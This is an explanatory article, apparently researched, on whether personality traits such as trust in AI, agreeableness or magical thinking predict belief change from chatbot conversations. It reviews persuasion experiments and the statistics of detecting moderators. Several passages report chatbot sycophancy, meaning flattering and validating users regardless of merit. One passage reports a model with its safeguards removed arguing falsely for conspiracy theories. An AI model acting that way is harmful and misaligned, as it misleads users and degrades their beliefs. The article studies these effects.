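# Which personality traits predict vulnerability to belief change from AI conversation

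## What belief change in a conversation with AI is, and how a trait is measured

In research on AI conversation, belief change is the difference between what a person believes after talking with a chatbot and what they would have believed without the conversation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to write fluent replies on almost any subject. Experiments since 2024 have shown that a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot can shift beliefs people hold confidently. Some people don't change their minds at all, while others go from near certainty to doubt.

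Psychologists use the word "trait" for a lasting difference between people. Some traits may predict whom a chatbot can most easily mislead, and candidates include hypnotic suggestibility, loneliness and a taste for magical thinking. Vulnerability here means a greater than average tendency to move towards false, unsupported or harmful beliefs because of a conversation. Dropping a false belief after hearing good evidence therefore doesn't count as vulnerability, even if the change is large.

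### Three different outcomes

People who worry about AI and belief may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often used as evidence for another.

The mildest kind is a change of attitude on a disputed issue, as when a voter talks to a chatbot about rent control and comes away somewhat more in favour of it. No fact settles whether the voter is now wrong. Researchers usually measure this kind of change by asking people before and after the conversation how much they agree with a statement, on a short scale. On such measures, chatbots seem about as persuasive as a competent person. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between language models and human persuaders, though the models in those studies are now old. Changes in moral judgement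 also belong in this category. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people talked both with a chatbot tuned to shift their moral judgements and with a neutral one, and rated the two about equally likeable and equally convincing. These ratings are a reason not to rely on people's own sense of whether a chatbot has persuaded them, though similar ratings from 53 people don't prove that nobody noticed the influence.

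Accepting a false factual claim is different because factual questions have right answers. If a chatbot convinces someone that aircraft trails contain mind-altering chemicals, that person's beliefs have become less accurate, whatever their values.

The most serious and rarest outcome is that an unusual or delusional belief develops or becomes more fixed. A delusion is a belief that a person holds with fixed conviction despite clear evidence against it, and that their culture does not explain. Someone who half suspects that strangers are sending them coded messages might become sure of it after weeks of encouraging conversation. Researchers cannot ethically try to produce this in volunteers, so the evidence comes mostly from reported cases and is very different from the evidence on attitudes.

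A trait could predict one of these outcomes but not the others, since they plausibly come about in different ways. Loneliness might keep a person talking to a chatbot for months, which would matter a lot when a strange idea takes hold slowly but hardly at all in a ten-minute experiment. A person who enjoys arguments might see through a bad one about vaccines and still build an elaborate theory around a private suspicion. These examples are guesses, but studies that measured more than one outcome have found such differences. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who knew more about AI had less trust in an assistant's competence, but their knowledge did not predict how far the assistant shifted their confidence in experts. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the size of the effect on attitudes was unrelated to the size of the effect on behaviour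 across 15 experimental conditions.

### A worked case: talking people out of conspiracy theories

Much of the current work began with an experiment that used a chatbot to try to make people's factual beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American adults to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that persuaded them. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed each answer into one sentence. Participants then rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only those who gave it at least 50.

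Participants were randomly assigned to a treatment or control group and then had three rounds of written conversation with the model, which took 8.4 minutes on average. In the treatment group, the model was given the participant's own reasons and told to argue against the theory as persuasively as it could. The control group talked with the same model about an unrelated topic, either the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Afterwards everyone rated the sentence again.

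The control group shows how much ratings would have fallen without the treatment. People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a slightly less extreme one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between, and some lower a rating after having time to think. In the first study, belief fell by only about 1 per cent among controls, compared with about 21 per cent among those who had argued with the model. The treatment lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did, and 27 per cent of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of controls. A second, larger study found a difference of 12.3 points between the groups.

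Costello and colleagues also followed up with the first study's participants after ten days and two months and found no significant drift back towards the old belief. About a third had dropped out by the second follow-up, which weakens the two-month result, though the treated participants who left had started with much the same beliefs as those who stayed.

Trust in generative AI and trust in institutions were consistently associated with larger falls in belief. Age, race, gender, education, political orientation and religiosity were not. People who called the theory extremely important to their worldview did move, but less, by roughly 6 points. When the researchers used a machine-learning method to estimate the effect for people with different combinations of characteristics, the estimates ranged from about 7 points to about 21.

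Individual scores vary widely around averages like these. The researchers also opened a public website where anyone could argue with the model. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) reports that, by visitors' own ratings, 61 per cent became less certain of their theory, 23 per cent did not change and 17 per cent became more certain. These visitors chose to come, some were plainly joking, and there was no control group, so the ratings don't show that the argument backfired on the 17 per cent. Because the same person can't both have the conversation and not have it, the belief change it causes in an individual can never be observed directly. Any claim that a trait makes the effect larger or smaller (that the trait is a moderator) therefore has to rest on comparisons between groups.

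### What followed, and why being moved is not a weakness

Later experiments tested which parts of the conversation matter. According to Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Esther Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points either way. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed features that might explain the effect one at a time. The effect was about as large when the replies were shorter or when people were told in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. It shrank when the evidence was removed. A model instructed to persuade without facts or reasoning lowered belief by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the usual version. The method also works, though less strongly, when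 little evidence exists yet. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested it within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points relative to control, with mixed evidence that the effect carried over to later events.

All this suggests that the people who changed their minds were mostly responding to reasons. In the original study, a professional fact-checker also rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true, and the conversation did not significantly reduce belief in the handful of cases where a participant had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. *Just the Facts* also reports, from the 2024 data, that participants who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness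 to weigh evidence against one's own views, changed more. They filled in that questionnaire after the conversation, so the order of cause and effect is a little uncertain. It would be wrong to call these people vulnerable, because they did what a sensible person does on learning something new.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a language model that was allowed to lie argue either for it or against it. When the model's safeguards were removed, belief rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for the conspiracy and fell by 12.1 among those who heard the case against it. The sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against.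 People respond to what looks like evidence, and they have little means of checking it during a conversation. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below where it had started, and instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions. A trait like this predicts how much belief changes, but whether the change harms a person depends on what the chatbot says, so a study in which the chatbot only tells the truth cannot identify vulnerable people by itself.

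### Sycophancy

In these experiments the researchers decided which way the model would argue. In everyday use the direction often comes from the user, because of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user regardless of the merits. The usual explanation is preference training, a late stage in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically that if answers endorsing a user's false belief score higher on average than answers correcting it, even light preference training will produce more endorsement. Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding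 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version validated doubts and fuelled anger, and partly blames a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. But preference training can't be the only cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each stage of training and found that, before any preference training, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they would show after it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these findings by separating two behaviours: deferring to a claim in the user's question, which is present in models that have only learned to predict text, and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, which mostly appears in later training. The most likely reading is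 that sycophancy begins in early training and later training can make it worse, though both teams worked with small models and the balance may differ in large commercial ones.

### Traits, states and scores

A trait is a lasting difference between people, while a state is a temporary condition, such as sleep loss or mania. The same word can refer to either. Anxiety the night before an exam is a state, but a tendency to be anxious most nights of the year is a trait. A trait measured in January should still help describe a person in June, but a state measured in January would not, because states can change within days.

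Most trait measures are questionnaires. *Just the Facts* measures actively open-minded thinking with six statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One is, roughly, that your beliefs matter more than the evidence against them. Agreeing with it is a sign of a closed mind, so the researchers reverse the answer, turning a 6 into a 1 and a 5 into a 2, before they combine all six answers into one score.

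That score means little until it is compared with other people's. Researchers make this comparison using the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average. In the 2024 experiment, participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories from 0 to 100, and the treated group averaged 38.6 with a standard deviation of 20.0. Someone who scored 58.6 was one standard deviation above the average, which, if scores follow a bell curve, is higher than about 84 per cent of the group. Effects are also measured in standard deviations. The 16.8-point fall in that experiment was 1.15 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of psychology, partly because everyone started in the top half of the scale and so had fairly similar initial ratings.

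Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives consistent results. One common index, Cronbach's alpha, asks whether the items of a questionnaire hang together. In its standardised form, for *k* items whose answers correlate with one another at *r* on average,

α = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*).

*Just the Facts* has a two-item scale whose items correlate at 0.45, which gives a rather poor alpha of 0.62. The 15 conspiracy items reached 0.90, which by the formula takes an average correlation of only about 0.38, because more items cancel out more of the noise. Alpha doesn't measure whether scores last. Researchers test that by giving the same people the same questionnaire weeks or months later and checking whether they keep their places in the ranking, as they must if the questionnaire is measuring a trait.

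Poor reliability makes real relationships look weaker. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a trait and belief change truly correlate at 0.30, and the trait scale has a reliability of 0.62 and the belief measure 0.70, the expected observed correlation is about 0.20. This matters for AI experiments in particular because many measure belief with a single slider.

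A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. By a convention that the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed, 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. Squaring the number gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, but it may be easier to think in people. If both measures follow bell curves, this is what the three values amount to:

| Correlation | Shared variation | Of 100 people above average on the trait, number above average on belief change |
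|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67 |

If there were no relationship, the last column would be 50. A prediction based on a correlation of 0.3, which is a good result in personality research, is still wrong for 40 of those 100 people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to post about a conspiracy theory. The change in their answers, weighted by what they wrote, correlated with the change in their own belief at 0.41 when the model had argued for the theory and 0.34 when it had argued against. Both measures were of the same person's response to the same conversation, so it would be hard for a questionnaire about someone's general habits of mind to predict belief change as well.

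## What it takes to show that a trait predicts vulnerability

A trait predicts vulnerability only if the conversation itself changes high scorers' beliefs more than low scorers'. To show that, researchers need a control group and a comparison of the conversation's effect on high and low scorers. It isn't enough to find that high scorers hold stranger beliefs after a conversation. People who score high on magical thinking, for example, hold more unusual beliefs almost by definition, so most of the people with the strangest beliefs after talking to a chatbot would be high scorers even if the conversation had no effect.

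### A worked example

Suppose researchers ask people to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they believe that dreams predict the future. The researchers divide the participants into high and low scorers on magical thinking, then randomly assign half of each group to talk to a chatbot that encourages the belief. The other half have no conversation. Everyone then rates the belief again.

| Group | Before | After, with the AI | After, without the AI | Effect of the AI |
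|---|---|---|---|---|
| High trait | 60 | 66 | 61 | 5 |
| Low trait | 20 | 26 | 21 | 5 |

Among people who used the chatbot, the final belief ratings were 66 in the group high in magical thinking and 26 in the group low in it. The chatbot added 5 points in both groups, so it didn't cause the gap between them. Final ratings alone could therefore make magical thinking look like a vulnerability, even though it didn't predict how far the chatbot moved people.

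Now suppose that the high scorers had ended at 69 with the AI and the low scorers at 23, with everything else the same. The effects would be 8 points and 2 points. The average effect would still be 5, but high scorers would be four times as vulnerable. Statisticians call this an interaction between the trait and the treatment, and they usually test for it with an equation like this one:

belief afterwards = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × AI + *b*₂ × trait + *b*₃ × (AI × trait)

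Here "AI" is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot and 0 for the rest, and "trait" is 1 for high scorers and 0 for low scorers. In the first version of the example, *b*₁ is 5, *b*₂ is 40 and *b*₃ is 0. In the second, *b*₁ is 2, *b*₂ is 40 and *b*₃ is 6. Only *b*₃ measures how the trait relates to vulnerability. A trait could have a *b*₂ of zero and a large *b*₃ if high and low scorers believed the same things until they talked to a chatbot. A survey that only correlates traits with beliefs would miss such a trait.

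Both groups also need to receive the same treatment. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had a chatbot discuss a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents heard the case for the proposal, and their support rose by about 15 points compared with a control group. Strong supporters heard the case against it, and their support fell by about 6. This comparison can't show whether opponents of drug legalisation are more persuadable, because the case for the proposal may simply have been better, or newer to the people who heard it.

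Even a sound statistical interaction between loneliness and talking to a chatbot doesn't show that loneliness causes the greater belief change, because researchers can randomise who talks to a chatbot but not who is lonely. If a chatbot changes lonely people's beliefs more, the reason might be their loneliness, their age or the hours they already spend online. Knowing the reason matters less for predicting who is at risk than for reducing the risk by treating loneliness.

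### Ceilings and extreme scores

People who already give the highest answer on a scale can't move any higher. Lin and colleagues found this ceiling effect when they asked American voters, before and after a conversation with a chatbot, how likely they were to vote in the 2024 presidential election. Among Trump supporters who first put the chance below 100 per cent, a pro-Trump chatbot left it 4.0 points higher than a pro-Harris chatbot did. Among those who had already said 100, the difference was 0.8 points. Among Harris supporters, the pro-Harris chatbot left it 5.2 points higher than the pro-Trump chatbot did for those who started below 100, and 0.5 points higher for those who started at 100.

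Calling the second group of voters strong-willed on this evidence would be an obvious mistake, but the same mistake is easier to make with unusual beliefs. If people who score high on a trait tend to hold a belief already, they start near the top of the belief scale and have little room to rise, so they look resistant to a chatbot that encourages the belief. In an experiment that tries to talk people out of it, high scorers have more room to fall and may look unusually open to correction. Both results can occur even if the trait has no effect on how people respond to a conversation.

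A control group doesn't remove this problem, which depends partly on the scale used to measure change. Suppose a conversation multiplies everyone's odds of believing something by 1.5. A person who began at 50 per cent moves to 60, while a person who began at 90 moves only to about 93. The effect is the same in odds but about three times as large for the first person in percentage points. An interaction between the trait and the conversation is more convincing if it holds on both scales, or if high and low scorers on the trait began with about the same level of belief.

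Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to soften when people are asked again, can also be mistaken for a trait effect. In the 2025 Canadian election, Mark Carney supporters who had said they were 100 per cent likely to vote gave an answer 1.2 points lower, on average, after talking to a pro-Carney chatbot. Those who had started lower went up by 5.4 points. The drop more likely occurred because people who start at 100 can only go down than because the chatbot put off Carney's most committed supporters. Lin and colleagues explain a smaller drop in Poland the same way.

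Likewise, if high scorers on some trait tend to give extreme first ratings, those ratings will move back towards the middle whatever the chatbot writes. A control group does account for this if researchers compare high scorers who had the conversation with high scorers who didn't.

### How many people an interaction takes

An experiment large enough to show that a chatbot changes beliefs is usually far too small to show whom it changes most. The reason is simple arithmetic. Every estimate has a standard error, which is roughly how far chance will typically throw it from the truth. If *N* people divide equally between treatment and control, and their ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the average effect is

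2σ / √*N*.

To test an interaction, researchers estimate the effect separately in two groups, each with half the people, and subtract one from the other. Both estimates are noisier than the overall average because they rest on fewer people, and the subtraction adds their noise together. The standard error becomes

4σ / √*N*,

which is twice as large. Since the error shrinks only with the square root of the sample, halving it takes four times as many people. If the trait is uncommon, things get worse. When a share *p* of people are high scorers, the standard error of the interaction is

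2σ / √(*N p* (1 − *p*)).

By the usual standard, a study should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 per cent significance level, and for that the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the sample sizes come out like this:

| What the researchers want to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 5 points | 500 |
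| A 5-point difference in effect between two equal halves | 2,000 |
| A 2.5-point difference in effect between two equal halves | 8,000 |
| A 5-point difference in effect between the top 5 per cent and everyone else | 10,500 |

Researchers can reduce all these numbers by adjusting for people's prior beliefs, which removes much of the noise, but the ratios stay the same. An unreliable questionnaire raises the numbers again.

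Small studies of many traits can also produce false positives. If 20 traits have no influence and a researcher tests each one at the 5 per cent level, on average one will look significant. Corrections for multiple tests guard against this, but they make real interactions harder to detect. A single study of 800 people therefore deserves some caution, whether it reports a moderator or finds none.

### The case that nearly everyone is susceptible

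The most direct evidence that sycophancy influences ordinary people comes from three experiments with 2,405 American adults, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In the first two experiments, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers whether they behaved badly. In all four, the forum had blamed the person asking. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that had been instructed to treat their actions as either reasonable or unreasonable.

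On a seven-point scale, people who got the sycophantic reply judged themselves more in the right by 2.07 and 1.55 points in the imagined quarrels and by 1.03 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human significantly changed these judgements.

The researchers also recorded age, gender, race, attitudes to AI, use of AI and the five broad personality traits, and found that sycophancy remained the dominant predictor after controlling for all of them. They conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible". An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains the detailed figures for the first and third experiments. In the live conversations, the effect of sycophancy on feeling in the right was 1.03 points without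 controlling for traits, 1.06 after controlling for them, and 1.08 after also controlling for the type of conflict.

That stability provides almost no evidence about vulnerability. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in agreeableness, age and everything else, so adding those traits to the equation should leave the average effect about the same, even if the chatbot moved agreeable people five times as far as disagreeable ones. In the terms of the worked example, Cheng and colleagues added *b*₂, but the relevant test is of *b*₃.

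The experiments tested about 20 interactions for each outcome. After correction for multiple tests, one was significant in the first experiment: people with more favourable attitudes to AI became surer that they were in the right after a sycophantic reply. This interaction wasn't significant in the live conversations. In the second experiment, the effect was larger among people who thought the adviser was objective, but that is an opinion about one adviser rather than a lasting trait. No interaction with a personality trait was significant after correction in any of the experiments.

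A trait could have made a considerable difference to people's susceptibility in the live experiment and still gone undetected. The coefficient for agreeableness had a standard error of about 0.07, and the standard error for its interaction with sycophancy should be about twice that. (Where Cheng and colleagues report both figures, the second is double the first: 0.041 and 0.082 for attitudes to AI and willingness to make amends.) For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the interaction, each extra point of agreeableness would therefore have had to change the effect of sycophancy by about 0.4 points, when the average effect was 1.03. With the correction for 20 tests, the change would have had to be even larger.

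Attitude to AI may have moderated the effect of sycophancy. In the first experiment, sycophancy reduced willingness to make amends by a further 0.21 points for each extra point of favourable attitude to AI. In the live experiment, which involved different people and real conflicts, the figure was 0.20. Neither result survived the correction alone, but the combined estimate is nearly four standard errors from zero, so two experiments that each found no moderator can together provide some evidence for one. However, this pattern was picked out afterwards from well over a hundred interactions, so it needs testing on new data.

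Two features of the design make any interaction here hard to interpret. Participants filled in the trait questionnaires after the conversation, and a flattering chatbot may have improved their attitudes to AI. The study also had no neutral comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as quiet approval. The 1.03 points are therefore the difference between people the chatbot sided with and people it criticised. If that difference is larger among AI enthusiasts, they might take either flattery or criticism more seriously, and only the first would be vulnerability to sycophancy.

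Lin and colleagues looked for differences in persuasion using chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100. Which candidate the chatbot argued for made a difference of about 3 points in the United States and about 10 in Canada and Poland. In Canada and Poland, the effect didn't depend significantly on which candidate people initially preferred. In the United States it did, but the effect changed by less than a point for each standard deviation of initial preference.

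The researchers used a causal forest to see who moved most. This machine-learning method repeatedly divides people into subgroups to find where the effect differs. They fitted it on some participants and estimated the effects on others. In Canada, the most important characteristic was trust in AI, and people who trusted AI more moved further. In Poland it was age, and older people moved less.

These analyses are exploratory, and the method will nearly always identify some characteristic as important, because it only requires that the forest divide people by that characteristic more than average. The Canadian forest also used data from only the 766 people who talked to the standard version of the chatbot. The top characteristic differed between the two countries, which is another reason not to read much into either result. Still, the wide range of estimated effects in the 2024 conspiracy experiment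 suggests that people did not all respond alike, even if some of that spread is noise.

Before any of this work on chatbots, the political scientist Alexander Coppock argued in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021) that information moves different groups in the same direction and by about the same amount. On a graph, Republicans and Democrats start at different heights, but their lines have roughly the same slope, as in the first version of the worked example. The claim covers facts and arguments, but not messages about which party supports what, which can push the two sides apart.

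Coppock (2016) examined 20 experiments and found no subgroup, by demographics or prior attitudes, whose views moved away from the information it received. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck similarly found that the effects of campaign advertising in 59 experiments were small regardless of who was watching.

One of Coppock's own examples shows how much difference "about the same" allows. He and two colleagues had people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Among 860 people recruited online, support rose by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale for Republicans and by 0.54 for Democrats. Coppock counts this as parallel persuasion because both groups moved the same way and the difference is mild by political standards. But Republicans moved about twice as far, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only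 about 2 per cent of the time.

A twofold difference in susceptibility matters little if the question is whether evidence can still persuade people who disagree, but a trait that doubled a person's susceptibility to a chatbot would be a major finding. Coppock's work is good evidence against the idea that some groups are immune to information or habitually react against it, though it doesn't rule out personality traits with effects this large.

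### Who and what the experiments leave out

In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), an online discussion of the book, the political scientist Jamie Druckman objected that Coppock had not explored whether persuasion varies with people's ability and motivation to think about a message, as established theories predict. The AI experiments have a similar gap. The 19 characteristics in the Canadian forest were demographic, political or about AI. Cheng and colleagues did measure personality, but with only two questions for each of five traits. These studies did not measure absorption, schizotypy, loneliness or suggestibility, so they are not evidence against those traits as predictors.

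Such samples also contain few people with extreme scores. A random group of 800 adults includes about eight from the top 1 per cent of any trait, or four in each arm of the experiment. Suppose sycophancy affected those eight ten times as strongly as everyone else. The average effect would rise by 9 per cent, or about 0.09 points in the live conversations, where the uncertainty around the average was more than twice that. So a finding that ordinary people are susceptible is compatible with a small minority being far more susceptible. Nor does it show that every ordinary person is susceptible, since an average of one point could mean that half the participants moved by two points and half didn't move.

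Researchers can reduce the sample they need by deliberately recruiting extreme scorers. If half the sample comes from the top 5 per cent of a trait, the required number falls from the 10,500 in the table above to 2,000. Finding a thousand such people would mean giving the questionnaire to about 20,000, but a short online questionnaire is cheap compared with a long experiment. The harder limit is that researchers cannot ethically encourage delusions in volunteers, least of all in the people most prone to them. Even with ordinary participants, Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone.

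Participants in experiments also know more than ordinary users do about what the AI is trying to do. People in the election study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Some may have been on their guard, and a trait such as suspiciousness may have a different effect when a chatbot simply seems to be helping.

People may differ in how much of a belief change they retain as well as in how far they move at first, and over months retention could matter more. The election conversations lasted about six minutes, and according to Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, about a third of the American effect remained weeks later. If a conversation each evening pushes two people 1 point each towards a false belief, one might keep 90 per cent of the accumulated change until the next evening and the other 97 per cent. They would look identical in a single-session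 experiment, but if the conversations continued indefinitely, the first would level off about 10 points from where they began and the second about 33. Nobody has measured such rates for real users, and an experiment with one conversation could not reveal them.

The number of conversations matters too. Andrew Little, another political scientist, noted in *Conversation Among Critics* that people who respond to information in the same way can still diverge in their beliefs if they see different information. Chatbot users largely choose how much they use the chatbot. In the live experiment, people who were more agreeable or more favourable to AI said they were more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions, so these traits might lead to more conversations without changing the effect of any one of them.

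## Broad personality traits, trust in AI and the search for a persuadable type

Psychologists were looking for people who are easy to persuade about anything long before chatbots existed. At Yale University in the 1950s, Irving Janis and Carl Hovland studied persuasibility, their term for consistent differences in how readily people respond to attempts to influence them. In *An Overview of Persuasibility Research* (1959), they pointed out that many of these differences apply only to certain messages or speakers. In one study they describe, antisemitic pamphlets appealed most to men who were already intolerant of Jews, or who were tolerant but insecure and full of hostility. In another, students who gave way more to authority figures than to their peers tended to be self-confident and to hold authoritarian views.

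Janis and Hovland mainly wanted to find traits that make a person easier to persuade whatever the message, speaker or setting. They imagined a separate equation for each kind of message, predicting belief change from a list of traits. A general trait would have a substantial weight in every equation. They also warned that a trait might seem general for a long time before researchers found that it mattered only for one-way mass media, not for conversation. Most of the older research used speeches, articles and leaflets, so its results may not apply to chatbots.

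### Why the most persuadable people may be in the middle

William McGuire (1968), in *Personality and Susceptibility to Social Influence*, explained why a simple search for such a trait could fail. A message changes someone's mind only if the person takes it in and then yields to it, so

chance of change = chance of taking the message in × chance of yielding to it.

Many traits raise one of these chances and lower the other. Intelligent people, for example, follow a complicated argument more easily, but they also find its faults more easily. With made-up numbers, the result might look like this:

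| Score on the trait | Chance of taking the message in | Chance of yielding | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| High | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

People with middle scores change most often. Low and high scorers change equally often, so the correlation between the trait and change is zero, and a researcher who looked only for a straight-line relationship would conclude that the trait doesn't matter. Even a researcher who looked for the peak might miss it, because a study would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 0.32 and 0.36.

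McGuire expected the peak to move with the message. If a message is so simple that everyone has a 0.9 chance of taking it in, the chances of change become 0.72, 0.54 and 0.36, and low scorers are the easiest to persuade. Chatbots may well have this effect, because a user who doesn't follow an argument can ask for it again in simpler words. Someone who used to ignore nonsense because it was complicated would then lose that protection, though this is only a prediction from the model.

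In *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (1992), Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood pooled earlier persuasion experiments to test McGuire's model. People with moderate self-esteem changed their opinions more than people with low or high self-esteem, as in the table. Less intelligent people were easier to influence, with no peak at moderate intelligence. In McGuire's terms, the greater resistance of intelligent people outweighed their better understanding. Education made no detectable difference in the 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories, but education is only a rough stand-in for intelligence, and the chatbot had good arguments.

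### The Big Five and the dark traits

Most personality research now uses five broad traits, called the Big Five: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (being careful and organised), extraversion (being outgoing), agreeableness (being trusting and cooperative) and neuroticism (being easily upset), whose opposite is emotional stability. *A Persuadable Type?* (Nai, Schemeil and Valli, 2023) tested whether these traits predict political persuasion, along with three "dark" traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others).

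The researchers asked 1,199 Americans to rate, from 0 to 10, their support for slowing the economy to counter climate change and for free trade. After each rating, participants read an argument against their own position, presented as coming from a bipartisan expert report, and then rated their support again. On each issue, about 43 per cent moved towards the counterargument, about 48 per cent didn't move, and the other 8 or 9 per cent moved further away. Of those who moved towards the counterargument, 30 per cent switched sides on climate and 26 per cent on trade.

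The researchers made a prediction about each trait, and only the one about conscientiousness held up. Conscientious people were harder to persuade, but this was significant only when the researchers combined the two issues. They had expected agreeable people to be easier to persuade and extraverts to be harder. Instead, among people whose views changed at all, agreeable people were less likely to switch sides and extraverts were more likely to. The researchers had also expected all three dark traits to be linked to resistance, but narcissistic people changed their views more and people high in psychopathy switched sides more often. Openness, emotional stability and Machiavellianism made no clear difference.

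It's hard to find a persuadable type in these results. Nai and colleagues suggest reasonable explanations for the surprising results, such as extraverts being impulsive, but they thought of them after seeing the data. They also measured each of the Big Five with only two statements. Everyone read a counterargument, so there was no control group to measure how much ratings would have changed anyway, and the analysis left out people who moved away from the counterargument. Careless answers can shift in either direction, but this method counts shifts toward the counterargument as persuasion and discards shifts away from it. A trait linked to careless answering could therefore look like one linked to being easy to persuade.

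### Talk2AI: four weeks of conversation

In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) looked for persuadable people among chatbot users and followed participants for longer than most experiments do. They collected the data in spring 2025. Of 2,644 Italian adults who registered, 770 (29 per cent) completed four weekly conversations and passed the quality checks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a Mistral model. Each person discussed one topic for all four weeks: climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation.

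Before every conversation, participants filled in three questionnaires: eight statements on trust in language models, ten on the Big Five personality traits and six on need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. They then set out their view in at least 50 words and exchanged ten messages with the chatbot. The screen suggested ways to challenge the chatbot, such as asking whether it was sure. The researchers also attached hidden instructions to participants' messages, telling the model to point out fallacies in their arguments, keep its replies to about 100 words and never let them change the subject. The instructions did not give the model a position to argue for.

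After each conversation, participants used 100-point sliders to rate how convinced they still were of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how human the chatbot had seemed. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than donate to a relevant charity.

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, analysed the resulting 3,080 conversations. People who began highly convinced of their arguments mostly stayed that way, but many still reported that the conversations had changed their opinion somewhat. Trust in language models best predicted how much change participants reported. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition also reported more change, though other research has found the opposite for need for cognition.

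The researchers reached these conclusions with two statistical methods. One was a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Starting from 58 possible predictors, including age, questionnaire scores and the emotional tone of the messages, the forest predicted 34 per cent of the variance in self-reported opinion change. Its predictions were still typically wrong by about 25 points on the 100-point slider, compared with about 31 points for guessing the average for every participant.

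The other method was a mixed model, a regression that also gives each participant a personal baseline, roughly the amount of change that person tends to report each week. The measured factors explained 17 per cent of the variance. They included the topic, the chatbot and the wording of the conversation as well as people's traits, so the traits alone can't account for all of that 17 per cent. Adding the personal baselines raised the figure to 55 per cent.

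The difference of 38 percentage points comes from steady differences between participants that the measured factors didn't capture. Some of it may be a real susceptibility that the questionnaires missed, but each person's baseline also includes their answering habits. Participants' answers clustered around 0, 50 and 100, and a person who leaves the slider in the middle every week would look moderately persuadable every week. Nobody could use these baselines to predict how a new user will respond, because estimating a baseline requires that person's answers after at least one conversation.

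### Can chatbots persuade only susceptible people?

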